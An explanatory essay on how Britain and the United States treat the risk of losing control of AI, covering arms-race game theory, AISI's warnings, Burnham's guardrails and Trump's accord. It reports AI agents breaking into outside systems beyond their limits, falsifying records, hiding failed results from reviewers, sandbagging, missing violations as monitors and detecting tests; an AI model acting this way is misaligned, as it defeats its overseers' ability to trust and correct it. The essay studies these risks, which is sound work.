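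The path to war they describe does not depend on superintelligence. Faster weapons leave leaders less time to think, and a state that is falling behind might let a machine decide when to launch nuclear weapons. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two governments could each believe they would win. Other scholars are less worried. James Fearon, for example, argues that states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. But leaders who wrongly feared a disarming first strike might still attack first in a crisis.

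Racing makes loss of control more likely by taking time and money away from safety research and discouraging rivals from sharing what they learn. The least cautious developer can also decide the outcome for everyone. Suppose ten developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, and they make their judgements independently. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

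1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%.

Such pressure can also arise without superpower rivalry. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that a government fighting a long civil war might deploy unreliable AI because it lacks soldiers and officials, though they consider this the most speculative part of their work.

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued instead that the danger was a reason for the United States to race well ahead of China, because it could then use part of its lead to make superintelligence safe. In the game, this means racing alone at a much lower risk. Rendall and colleagues object that China might attack before the lead was secure, and that the American government might not use the lead to improve safety. A monopoly could also help a would-be dictator inside the United States.

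They would rather have governments work together on AI safety or, failing that, share their research. No state benefits when a rival loses control of its AI, and during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The precedent is encouraging, but in the game, sharing research can also lead both states to race. If it cut the risk of catastrophe to 5% when one state races and 7% when both do, racing alone would be worth 3.5 points, and a state would no longer do best by holding back when its rival did. Both would race and get 1.3 points each, which is more than the zero they get from a dangerous race but less than half of what they get if both hold back. Safety research therefore works best alongside an agreement to limit racing.

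### The case against treating AI as a security threat

Rendall and colleagues find little public evidence that China is racing to superintelligence, but think it might start if American officials keep insisting that it is. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to China back to 2017 and reports that technology companies soon used them to resist regulation. An early example was Mark Zuckerberg's testimony to the Senate in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal. The companies' interest in the argument doesn't make it false, but it is a good reason to look for independent evidence.

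Government involvement could also lead to more secrecy. The public learned how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face largely because the companies and outside investigators published accounts. A classified project might have hidden the episode, and other developers could have repeated the same mistakes. Government bodies can disclose failures too, as AISI did when it published a report on its own agents' misconduct. But a military programme trying to stay ahead of an enemy would have much stronger reasons to conceal its failures, and concealing them would make it harder for rivals to trust each other.

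The journalist Sam Biddle objects instead that fear of rogue AI distracts people from what armies are already doing with the technology. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) complains that predictions of extinction remain vague about how it would happen, while a real danger had just passed with little notice. CNN reporters Lillis and Cohen (2026) had revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that an American intelligence report wrongly identified a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Biddle, an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a language model to produce the report. The military prepared to intercept the ship by force. Mehta (2026) reports in *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* that officials found the mistake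 shortly before the operation.

An interception would not necessarily have led to war, so Biddle's headline overstates the evidence. But the incident supports his main point, because it required neither a superhuman machine nor one with its own goals. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, likewise argues that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and salvation draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while technology executives get rich. A lawyer at the Brennan Center, an American legal institute, told The Intercept that existing models push military decision-makers towards nuclear escalation. The lawyer could want limits on such systems without believing in a machine takeover.

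Biddle shows that extinction gets far more attention than these dangers, but it is harder to establish that concern about extinction causes people to neglect them. The two concerns also overlap. In October, *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) reported on documents showing that the US military is trying to use autonomous AI agents to hack its adversaries. Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI exceeded their limits on hacking tasks, and an agent that did so in a military operation could hit a hospital or a neutral country.

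False intelligence reports could make a government more likely to race. In the first version of the game with a risk of catastrophe, a government that is 60% sure its rival will hold back should do the same. If an analyst's language model then produces false evidence of a secret Chinese or American superintelligence project, and this lowers the government's confidence to 40%, its best reply is to race.

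## How the United Kingdom has treated the threat

In its National AI Strategy of September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, the British government wrote that it took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. By December 2026 the prime minister was publicly warning that AI could outrun human control, and his own experts had told him that nobody knows how to guarantee that a model does what its developers intend. Parliament had still not passed a law to address that danger.

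### What the official documents named

The 2021 strategy was mostly about skills, investment and growth, with a short passage on AGI. In that passage, ministers accepted that AI might reach human level and might then not do as people wished, but they didn't mention "loss of control" or extinction. Their practical commitment, which bound only the government, was to assess the long-term risks.

In a speech in October 2023, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. He quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement about the risk of extinction from AI, but added that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet. A week later he hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised possible "unintended issues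 of control relating to alignment with human intent" and the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration does not mention extinction and has no legal force.

Britain's emergency planners were more cautious. Their National Risk Register of August 2023 listed AI as a chronic risk that could cause harms such as misinformation and reduced economic competitiveness. It mentioned neither loss of control nor extinction, although the summit was three months away. The current 2026 register concentrates on acute emergencies, so officials would have to write up loss of control as an acute scenario before they could score it alongside floods and pandemics.

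The National Security Strategy of June 2025 treats AI mainly as a technology that Britain needs in order to compete with other states. It does not list AI escaping human control, or human extinction caused by AI, as a separate category of threat. That October, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned more directly of "potential future risks from non-human, autonomous AI systems" that may evade human control. The House of Lords Library quotes him in its briefing for a debate on 8 January 2026. His warning concerned the second of the three claims, that people could lose control. He said he was not forecasting the plot of a Hollywood film, and presented the risk as something for MI5 to start thinking about.

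### An institute without legal powers

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has done most of the government's work on loss of control over AI. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and its first plans for testing models included loss of control. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it in February 2025. His announcement emphasised weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, and ruled out work on bias or freedom of speech. But Kyle also wrote to Parliament that the government had to consider risks "from the models themselves", citing an international scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio.

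The institute's first Frontier AI Trends Report supports his view. According to the trade association techUK, the report examined two abilities that could lead to loss of control: copying oneself without being told to, and "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly in a test. Models had more and more of the skills needed to copy themselves across the internet, but were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Some could sandbag when researchers prompted them to. AISI has also described a worst case, a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". Westminster Brief reported that a member of the House of Lords raised this with a minister, who said that existing regulators would deal with AI, informed by AISI's findings.

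AISI can test only the models that companies give it, because it has no legal power to compel them to share, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. They credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, and count ten other countries that have set up similar bodies. In September the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. By 12 October AISI was testing the latest generation of models, after the government had worked with developers and the United States to arrange it. Having to negotiate for access puts AISI in a weak position to deliver bad news, since the company can be less helpful next time.

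The companies' promises are voluntary too. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, which Britain co-hosted, 16 AI companies promised to set limits on acceptable risk and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks within those limits. In a letter published by UK Parliament after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, one of its committees asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and what reporting requirements covered such incidents.

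### The measures of October 2026

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and gave his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the cabinet table. In his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (12 October 2026), Narayan spoke of crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence" and promised to build machines that leave humans in charge. He compared the task with that of the factory inspectorate of 1833, which started with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because the state could not enforce them.

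Narayan expects superintelligence but is much less worried about extinction. When asked about a former Anthropic employee's warning that AI could kill everyone, the minister said that governments had to take such warnings seriously and that he was concerned about models going beyond what people had asked of them (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'*). But he thought the "logical loops" needed to make this an existential question were "quite significant and severe". He was more focused on cyberattacks, and also worried about biological and chemical weapons.

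The measures he announced fit that view. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes two pilots in which frontier AI helped find and fix over a thousand potential weaknesses in government computer systems. The government will extend the programme. The other main proposals were still at an early stage.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would tighten security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. The government said it would explore strengthening the bill and the wider rules against AI risks, including "AI loss of control risk, where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight", but a promise to explore commits ministers to very little. They might require a hospital to limit what an AI agent can do on its network, or require the agent's developer to prove that it can be stopped, but the government has not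 chosen between these very different laws.

Ministers will also look at how to identify and report near misses. British pilots and air traffic controllers report near-collisions to a board that looks for the cause without assigning blame, so the industry can learn from them. For AI, the difficult decision is who has to report. When Claude broke into outside organisations during Anthropic's tests, neither of the victims it reached had noticed, so a duty on victims would have produced no reports. The duty would need to cover developers, even for incidents that harmed nobody, and testers, since AISI had its own incident in July.

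AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre are working out how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents, which could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for. They will have to settle questions such as who can order a data centre to disconnect a customer outside office hours, and what to do if a hospital depends on the same data centre. An agent running on computers abroad would be harder to stop, because British officials cannot, for example, order an American company to switch it off.

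### AISI's letter to the prime minister

On 29 November AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent Burnham a four-page assessment, the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). His office published it the next day. The letter goes further than earlier British documents by connecting loss of control to recursive self-improvement.

The argument starts with what companies already do. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives two of the letter's figures, both from the companies themselves. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

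Neither figure measures how much faster research is going. OpenAI's puts a price on how much its agents were used, which could be high even if much of the work was useless. As for Anthropic's, if AI had taken over 26% of the work completely and nothing else had changed, research could go at most

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast.

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models almost twice as fast as before. That estimate is higher, perhaps because AI also helps with work that people lead. The growth in Anthropic's figure is more striking than its level. Two more doublings would take it past 100%, though the last part of the work may be by far the hardest to hand over to AI.

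The letter's second point is that safety methods are not ready for this. De Zoete and Burnikell told Burnham that there are no known methods for ensuring that a model "consistently acts as its developers intend", and no reliable evidence that current techniques can make more capable systems safe. This lack of guarantees doesn't show that the techniques will fail, and models could still behave well nearly all the time. But missing evidence of safety is a reason for caution, as it would be for a regulator deciding whether to license a new aircraft.

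AISI's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which Faisal also describes, illustrate the problem. The model hid failed results from reviewers. When it acted as the reviewer, it missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it checked, and in 51% when it could also see the chain of thought, the written reasoning behind the behaviour. The reasoning may have made the violations look justified, in which case a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can do worse than one that sees only its actions. The model also suspected in 85% of runs that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. In December AISI added that models are becoming harder to monitor.

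The AI abilities that need oversight are growing quickly. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports AISI's finding that the length of hacking and other cyber tasks that AI can complete alone had been doubling every eight months, and by February was doubling in under five. An eight-month doubling time multiplies the length by 2.8 in a year, and a five-month one by 5.3. The strongest models released since February have improved even faster.

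De Zoete and Burnikell "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that on the current course AI's capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them. Burnham read this passage to Parliament, and it is quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). It includes no probability or date, and the "potentially significant consequences for harm" it mentions might mean anything from a series of bad cyberattacks to a catastrophe, so a planner couldn't turn it into a score on the risk register. It is still remarkable that a government's own technical experts told a prime minister this, and their uncertainty is no reason to discount the warning, since they also lack evidence that oversight will keep up.

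### Burnham's four guardrails

Burnham responded on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He said the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction, and that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". This went further on control than his answer in September, when MPs asked him about an Anthropic researcher's warning of extinction and he spoke only of "risks to national security". He still did not make extinction the reason for acting, and said the outlook was not "all doom".

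He wants governments to agree on four principles, or guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

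The first guardrail requires something that, according to AISI, nobody knows how to guarantee. If governments applied it literally as a condition for releasing a model, they would have to forbid every frontier model on the market, while a loose reading would let any company claim to meet it. The second and third are less ambitious but more useful at present, because a government can check whether a company reported an incident or let an inspector in. They would also produce the evidence needed to make the first more precise. The fourth is so broad that governments are unlikely to vote against it.

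Burnham hopes to turn the guardrails into a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. AISI is due to publish proposed standards before a G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker between rivals since at least September, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of Politico's reporting, lists obstacles including American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies, disagreements at home and a very tight timetable.

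The G20 leaders' summit is not until November 2027, and Burnham admitted that the world could not wait that long. If the length of cyber tasks that AI can do keeps doubling every five months, AI will be able to do tasks almost five times as long by then. G20 agreements are also political promises that no court can enforce. A compact could still be useful if it led states to accept the same tests and incident reports, since a state is more likely to hold back from a race when it can see what its rival is doing.

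Burnham also cited a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions to show why the subject was urgent. He said its speed and nature suggested that AI tools had enabled it, though investigations were continuing. However, an attack in which criminals or a foreign state use AI is misuse, and is little evidence of whether AI will escape its developers' control. Better defences help against both misuse and loss of control, which may be why the government spends so much of its money on them.

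### What is law and what is only a plan

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Duty on developers to let AISI test their models | None; access is voluntary |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Before Parliament |
| Rules on loss of control, and near-miss reporting | Under study |
| Response plan for incidents involving AI agents | Under study |
| AI Cabinet Committee, with Burnham in the chair | Announced |
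| £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils | In the Budget |
| National Cyber Action Plan | Due on 9 December |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed for 2027 |

The funding is the firmest of the new commitments, but the government hasn't said how it will be split between testing and ordinary cybersecurity. The bill, when it passes, will extend its rules to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computers, and will require serious attacks to be reported to the authorities within 24 hours. The Prime Minister's Office did not mention loss of control in its 30 November summary of the bill. The only amendment it announced was a commitment to review whether the rules should cover government services.

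Narayan's written statement to Parliament on 7 September, his October speech and Burnham's remarks to the committee express policy but create no duties for companies. Existing criminal law does little to make up for this. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes hacking a crime only if a person knows the access is unauthorised, which is hard to apply when a company's AI agent breaks into a computer system during a test and nobody at the company has noticed.

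Labour's 2024 manifesto, which oliritchie quotes in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, committed the party to "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". But the government will seek an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). One reason to seek agreement first is that most frontier models come from American companies, and a British law cannot stop a company from training a model in California. However, Britain could require companies to let AISI test a model before they sell it to British customers, and it does not need China's consent for that. Having such a law might also help Britain persuade other countries to adopt one.

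### Critics on both sides

Some politicians want much stronger action. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham in September to support the MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, but the government replied that this was not the right approach, as Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The House's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* argues that Britain must prepare for the possibility that not even their creators can reliably control the most advanced systems. Darren Jones, a former chief secretary to the prime minister, opposes banning scientific work but wants a treaty for the "safe and regulated development of superintelligence", according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*.

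A ban on superintelligence in Britain alone would affect Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. But the company could move the work to its American offices, and Britain would then lose the research and some of its influence over it. Parliament would also have to define superintelligence clearly enough for a court to apply the definition before any such system existed. A limit on training without human supervision, or on the computing power used for it, would be easier to enforce, though it would also restrict some harmless projects.

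A more modest demand is official recognition of the threat. In a July article about the campaign group ControlAI, Berger told Fortune (2026) that success would include having superintelligence "formally recognized as a national and global security threat". Burnham's speech in November came close to doing this. But the next prime minister could easily drop a position set out in a speech, whereas an entry in the risk register would give departments a scenario to plan for.

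Others have long thought that Britain pays too much attention to speculative dangers. In an open letter to Sunak before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals complained that the summit had shut out the workers and communities AI was already affecting. In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, Moody (2026) takes the summer's incidents, including AISI's, seriously, but objects that calling agents "rogue" treats software like a person and obscures important issues. He is criticising the language used for the incidents rather than British policy.

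Ministers have mostly avoided justifying their measures by the risk of extinction, which weakens the charge of alarmism, and Narayan openly doubts that risk. The measures they have funded or put before Parliament would be worth considering even if no AI ever tried to escape, because hospitals need protection from human hackers anyway. The critics who want the government to do more have the better case on AISI's powers. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found in October that the government was struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address. The government could give AISI a legal right to test models without settling either question, and the results might show that a danger was smaller than people had feared.

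## How the United States has treated the threat

Most of the companies that build frontier AI are American, so the United States could impose by law much of what Britain has to negotiate. It did a little of this under President Joe Biden, when it required developers to report on their most powerful models. Donald Trump cancelled the requirement on the day he returned to office in January 2025, and his administration has since relied mainly on voluntary promises. In September 2026 he called the fear that a superintelligence could threaten human existence a hoax, according to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*. Later that month he ordered federal agencies to call all AI "super intelligence".

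### From a distant worry to a reporting rule

The White House considered superintelligence as early as October 2016. In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a committee of President Barack Obama's National Science and Technology Council described an intelligence explosion like Good's and acknowledged that it could, at worst, lead to human extinction. But the committee agreed with most industry experts that general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

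The committee mainly argued that the government should do almost the same things in the near term whether or not those concerns were justified. It wanted the government to fix the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already had and fund research on later ones. This was sensible when the most impressive AI system played Go. It is harder to defend now that people are proposing limits on recursive self-improvement, because such limits could have serious drawbacks and make sense mainly if the concerns have some basis.

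The National Intelligence Council, which writes long-range analysis for the director of national intelligence, sounded more alarmed. In *Global Trends 2040* (2021), it put "runaway AI" on a short list of man-made existential risks, next to engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war. It didn't explain how AI might run away, and it described all such events as unlikely, hard to forecast and expensive to prepare for. The Council also said the report did not represent American policy or the agreed view of the intelligence agencies, so it is not a finding by American intelligence that AI threatens humanity. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Trump's intelligence director, closed the group that produced the series, accusing it of a partisan agenda.

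Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill. The Act defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction, which is narrower than Ord's definition. If machines ruled forever over a living humanity, that would count only as a global catastrophe, the Act's term for events that seriously harm or set back civilisation. The Act requires the Department of Homeland Security to assess such risks within a year and then every ten years. The listed risks include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, and accidental or deliberate threats from emerging technologies. The list doesn't name AI, but AI clearly belongs in the last category.

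RAND published its assessment for the department in October 2024, about ten months after the deadline. Its researchers thought that AI could make other catastrophes worse, including nuclear war and pandemics, and might lead to human disempowerment, but they found the likelihood very uncertain. The Act does not restrict AI developers. Besides the assessment, it ordered emergency planners to work out how to meet people's basic needs after a catastrophe. Such a plan would help after a volcanic winter, but much less if people had permanently lost control of the food supply to machines.

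Biden's Executive Order 14110 had legal force and put duties on developers. He signed it on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. It defined a class of powerful models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety, and gave three examples of how. A model might help amateurs make weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks, or permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The third example is also the second of the three claims in the argument for existential risk, though the order didn't mention extinction.

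Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950 that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Until officials set a better threshold, the duty to report applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, roughly five times what outsiders estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4. Its developer had to tell the government about the training, how it protected the finished model from theft, and the results of safety tests. Owners also had to report any computer cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second. At full theoretical speed, the smallest such cluster could reach the threshold for a model in

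10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days,

so officials would usually know about the machine before it had produced a reportable model. But the order required only reports. A developer could submit an alarming test result and release the model anyway. A fixed threshold would also miss more dangerous models over time, as developers learned to get the same abilities from less computing.

The White House said it revoked Biden's order because the order "hinders AI innovation and imposes onerous and unnecessary government control" (Fox News, 2025). Three days later Trump signed another order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It required officials to review every policy and regulation that had followed from Biden's order, according to the text published by the Benton Institute.

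### What the State Department paid for

The most alarming American document with a government connection is *Defense in Depth*, published in March 2024 by Gladstone AI. The State Department had paid the small company about $250,000 to study the security risks of advanced AI. *Defense in Depth* divides the danger into weaponisation and loss of control, and warns that in the worst case it could amount to an extinction-level threat. It proposes a new federal agency and a ban on training models above a set amount of computing power.

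The report carries a notice that its contents do not reflect the views of the State Department or the American government, though readers of the headlines could easily have taken it for an official finding. Neither Biden nor Trump adopted the proposed ban. The contract shows that in late 2022, around when ChatGPT came out, some officials thought the question was worth paying someone to answer, but not that they accepted the report's conclusions.

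Biden's National Security Memorandum of October 2024 set policy, mostly on how defence and intelligence agencies should adopt AI quickly and keep the country ahead of its rivals. It also required the US AI Safety Institute, then the American counterpart of Britain's AISI, to test at least two frontier models within 180 days if their developers agreed. The tests were to check whether a model could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" and whether it could automate the development of other models with dangerous abilities. The second test covers part of recursive self-improvement. A companion document forbade agencies to remove people from presidential decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons.

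The memorandum's orders applied to agencies, and companies could refuse the tests. It is still the clearest sign that American planners took loss of control seriously as a technical possibility, because they told officials what to look for.

### Falling behind as the main danger

A month later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, drew a very different conclusion from the power of AGI. Its first recommendation of 2024 was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, which it defined as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Most researchers would call that superintelligence. The recommendation covered contracts, funding and priority access to supplies, but not how to keep such a system under control.

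The commission can only advise, and Congress did not create the programme. In his November 2025 order launching the Genesis Mission, Trump compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's, but the mission's purpose is to apply AI to scientific research. A crash programme to build AGI might provoke the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect.

Trump's AI Action Plan, the policy published in July 2025, says in its introduction that "the AI race is America's to win". The plan recommends some work that would help people control AI, including research into how frontier models work and testing by officials for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The reason it gives for the research is that the armed forces can't rely on systems whose behaviour nobody can predict. It doesn't warn that people could lose control of AI or that AI could cause human extinction. The research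 could reduce either of those risks, but a government that funds it only to make military systems dependable has less reason to continue once they are dependable enough.

The National Security Strategy of late 2025 has even less on the subject. It treats AI as a field in which American technology and standards should "drive the world forward", and does not list AI itself among the threats. Tech Policy Press' *Timeline of Trump White House Actions and Statements on Artificial Intelligence* describes a first year in which the administration pursued American "supremacy" through deregulation, faster permits for data centres and efforts to override state rules.

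Some state rules do cover loss of control. A California law of September 2025 requires developers to report certain serious incidents. These include a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. Three months later Trump signed an order against what the administration calls an inconsistent and costly set of state laws. Congress was less dismissive of the long-term question. The defence act it passed that December told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee to plan for AGI and other AI more advanced than any existing system.

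By June 2026, AI's hacking skills had led the White House to return partly to the Biden administration's approach. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) summarises an order that set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and a voluntary scheme to give the government early access to the most capable models. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licences or permits for AI models. It selects models by their cyber abilities, whereas Biden's definition also covered models that deceive their overseers. The tests would therefore miss a model that is very good at deception but only average at hacking.

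### What Trump means by "super intelligence"

The dispute became public in September 2026, after the summer's incidents. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a coordinated slowdown to allow more time to evaluate new models, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. Trump rejected the idea in the post where he used the word "hoax". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

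On 29 September, Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use, and he has asked Congress to put the new term into law. Croxton (2026) points out in *'Super Intelligence'* that the term already had a technical meaning. Researchers reserve it for AI far beyond human ability, but Trump uses it for all AI, including spam filters.

The change makes official texts harder to interpret. The White House's *Lead the World in SI* credits the president with "accelerating innovation in super intelligence". This probably refers to AI of every kind, though under the researchers' definition it would mean the government was hurrying to build machines that surpass people. An American official who now promises to lead the world in super intelligence may have no view on whether AI will surpass people. The confusion also affects anyone who wants limits,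 because a treaty banning superintelligence would appear to ban all AI in the new federal vocabulary.

### A "morally binding" accord

On the day he signed the renaming order, Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long, plus a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks frontier developers to set up:

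1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. The company should also make sure that its models don't hack into other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this work and receives the reports.

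Shortly after calling the existential danger a hoax, the president signed a text that treats misaligned models and unintended hacking as risks to guard against. The two positions are compatible, since someone can accept that AI agents sometimes break into computers and still doubt that they could end humanity.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report, published the same day, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The fourth layer addresses this failure, because executives would find it harder to ignore a warning that had also gone to a board committee.

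How much protection the layers give depends on whether they fail separately. Suppose each of the first three misses one serious problem in five. If their failures are independent, all three miss the same problem only

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

of the time. But if they all rely on the same records, and an agent has falsified them, all three could miss it together, and the figure could rise towards 20%. Some agents in the Hugging Face attack did falsify their records, so auditors would need evidence that agents could not edit.

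Trump described the accord as "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". According to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but the accord creates no legal duty now. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that the companies remain free to decide the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*). A company could choose a friendly auditor, give it a narrow question and still claim to have complied.

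The promises might gain some legal force through consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has done so when companies broke their own published privacy promises. The FTC could try the same against a signatory that advertised outside audits but never had any. It would have a much weaker case against a signatory whose audits were merely poor, because the accord doesn't define a good audit.

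Vinh Nguyen, formerly chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, expects the government to let the six companies form a self-regulatory organisation. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, he compares it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American stockbrokers. The Authority has thousands of members, as well as directors who represent the public. Unlike the accord, it is also backed by law. Most brokers must belong to it to do business, and a government regulator can overrule it, whereas an AI company could leave a voluntary organisation whenever the rules became inconvenient.

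Nguyen thinks nobody will trust the companies if they alone define safety and judge their own results. He wants a national laboratory to help decide what to measure, and a role for outside groups and allied bodies such as Britain's AISI. He expects that companies on their own would concentrate on whether AI can develop itself, how well it can help with cyberattacks and weapons, and how controllable it is. Nguyen considers this list too narrow, but it includes self-development and controllability, which matter most for loss of control. For that risk, who would see the results is a bigger problem with self-regulation than what the companies would measure.

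### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI. He said its purpose is to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect Americans' interests (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Its chair, Jay Clayton, oversees the country's intelligence agencies and previously ran the Securities and Exchange Commission. The vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries are also members, and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice advises from outside government. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

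The Force's charter calls for plans to deal with "SI-enabled threats to our society" while "preventing overregulation and regulatory capture", according to *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026). Since "SI" now means any AI, such a threat could be anything from a criminal using a chatbot to an AI agent that nobody can stop. Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules meant to restrain them, usually to keep out smaller competitors. This concern is reasonable, but an accord that invites six of the largest companies to write the safety standards carries the same risk.

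The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which started the 120-day countdown to its deadline of 12 February 2027. Reuters' *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026) describes how the work is divided.

| Task | Who leads it | Main position |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and response | Emil Michael | Chief technology officer at the Pentagon |
| Critical infrastructure | Scott Kupor | Head of the government's personnel office |
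| Law enforcement and responsibility | Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the FTC |
| Carrying out the accord | Jay Clayton and Sean Cairncross | Director of national intelligence; national cyber director |
| Study of AI risks | David Sacks | Outside adviser |

The risk study, which the Force commissioned from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, is the part most relevant to loss of control. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the study will cover infrastructure and cybersecurity; biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". The last heading could lead to a serious examination of whether people can keep control of more capable models, or to only a brief discussion of which company is liable when an agent misbehaves. Sacks had already told CBS that safety was up to the developers.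 He can still lead a fair study despite his firm views, but readers will have good reason to check whether it deals with the evidence from the summer's incidents.

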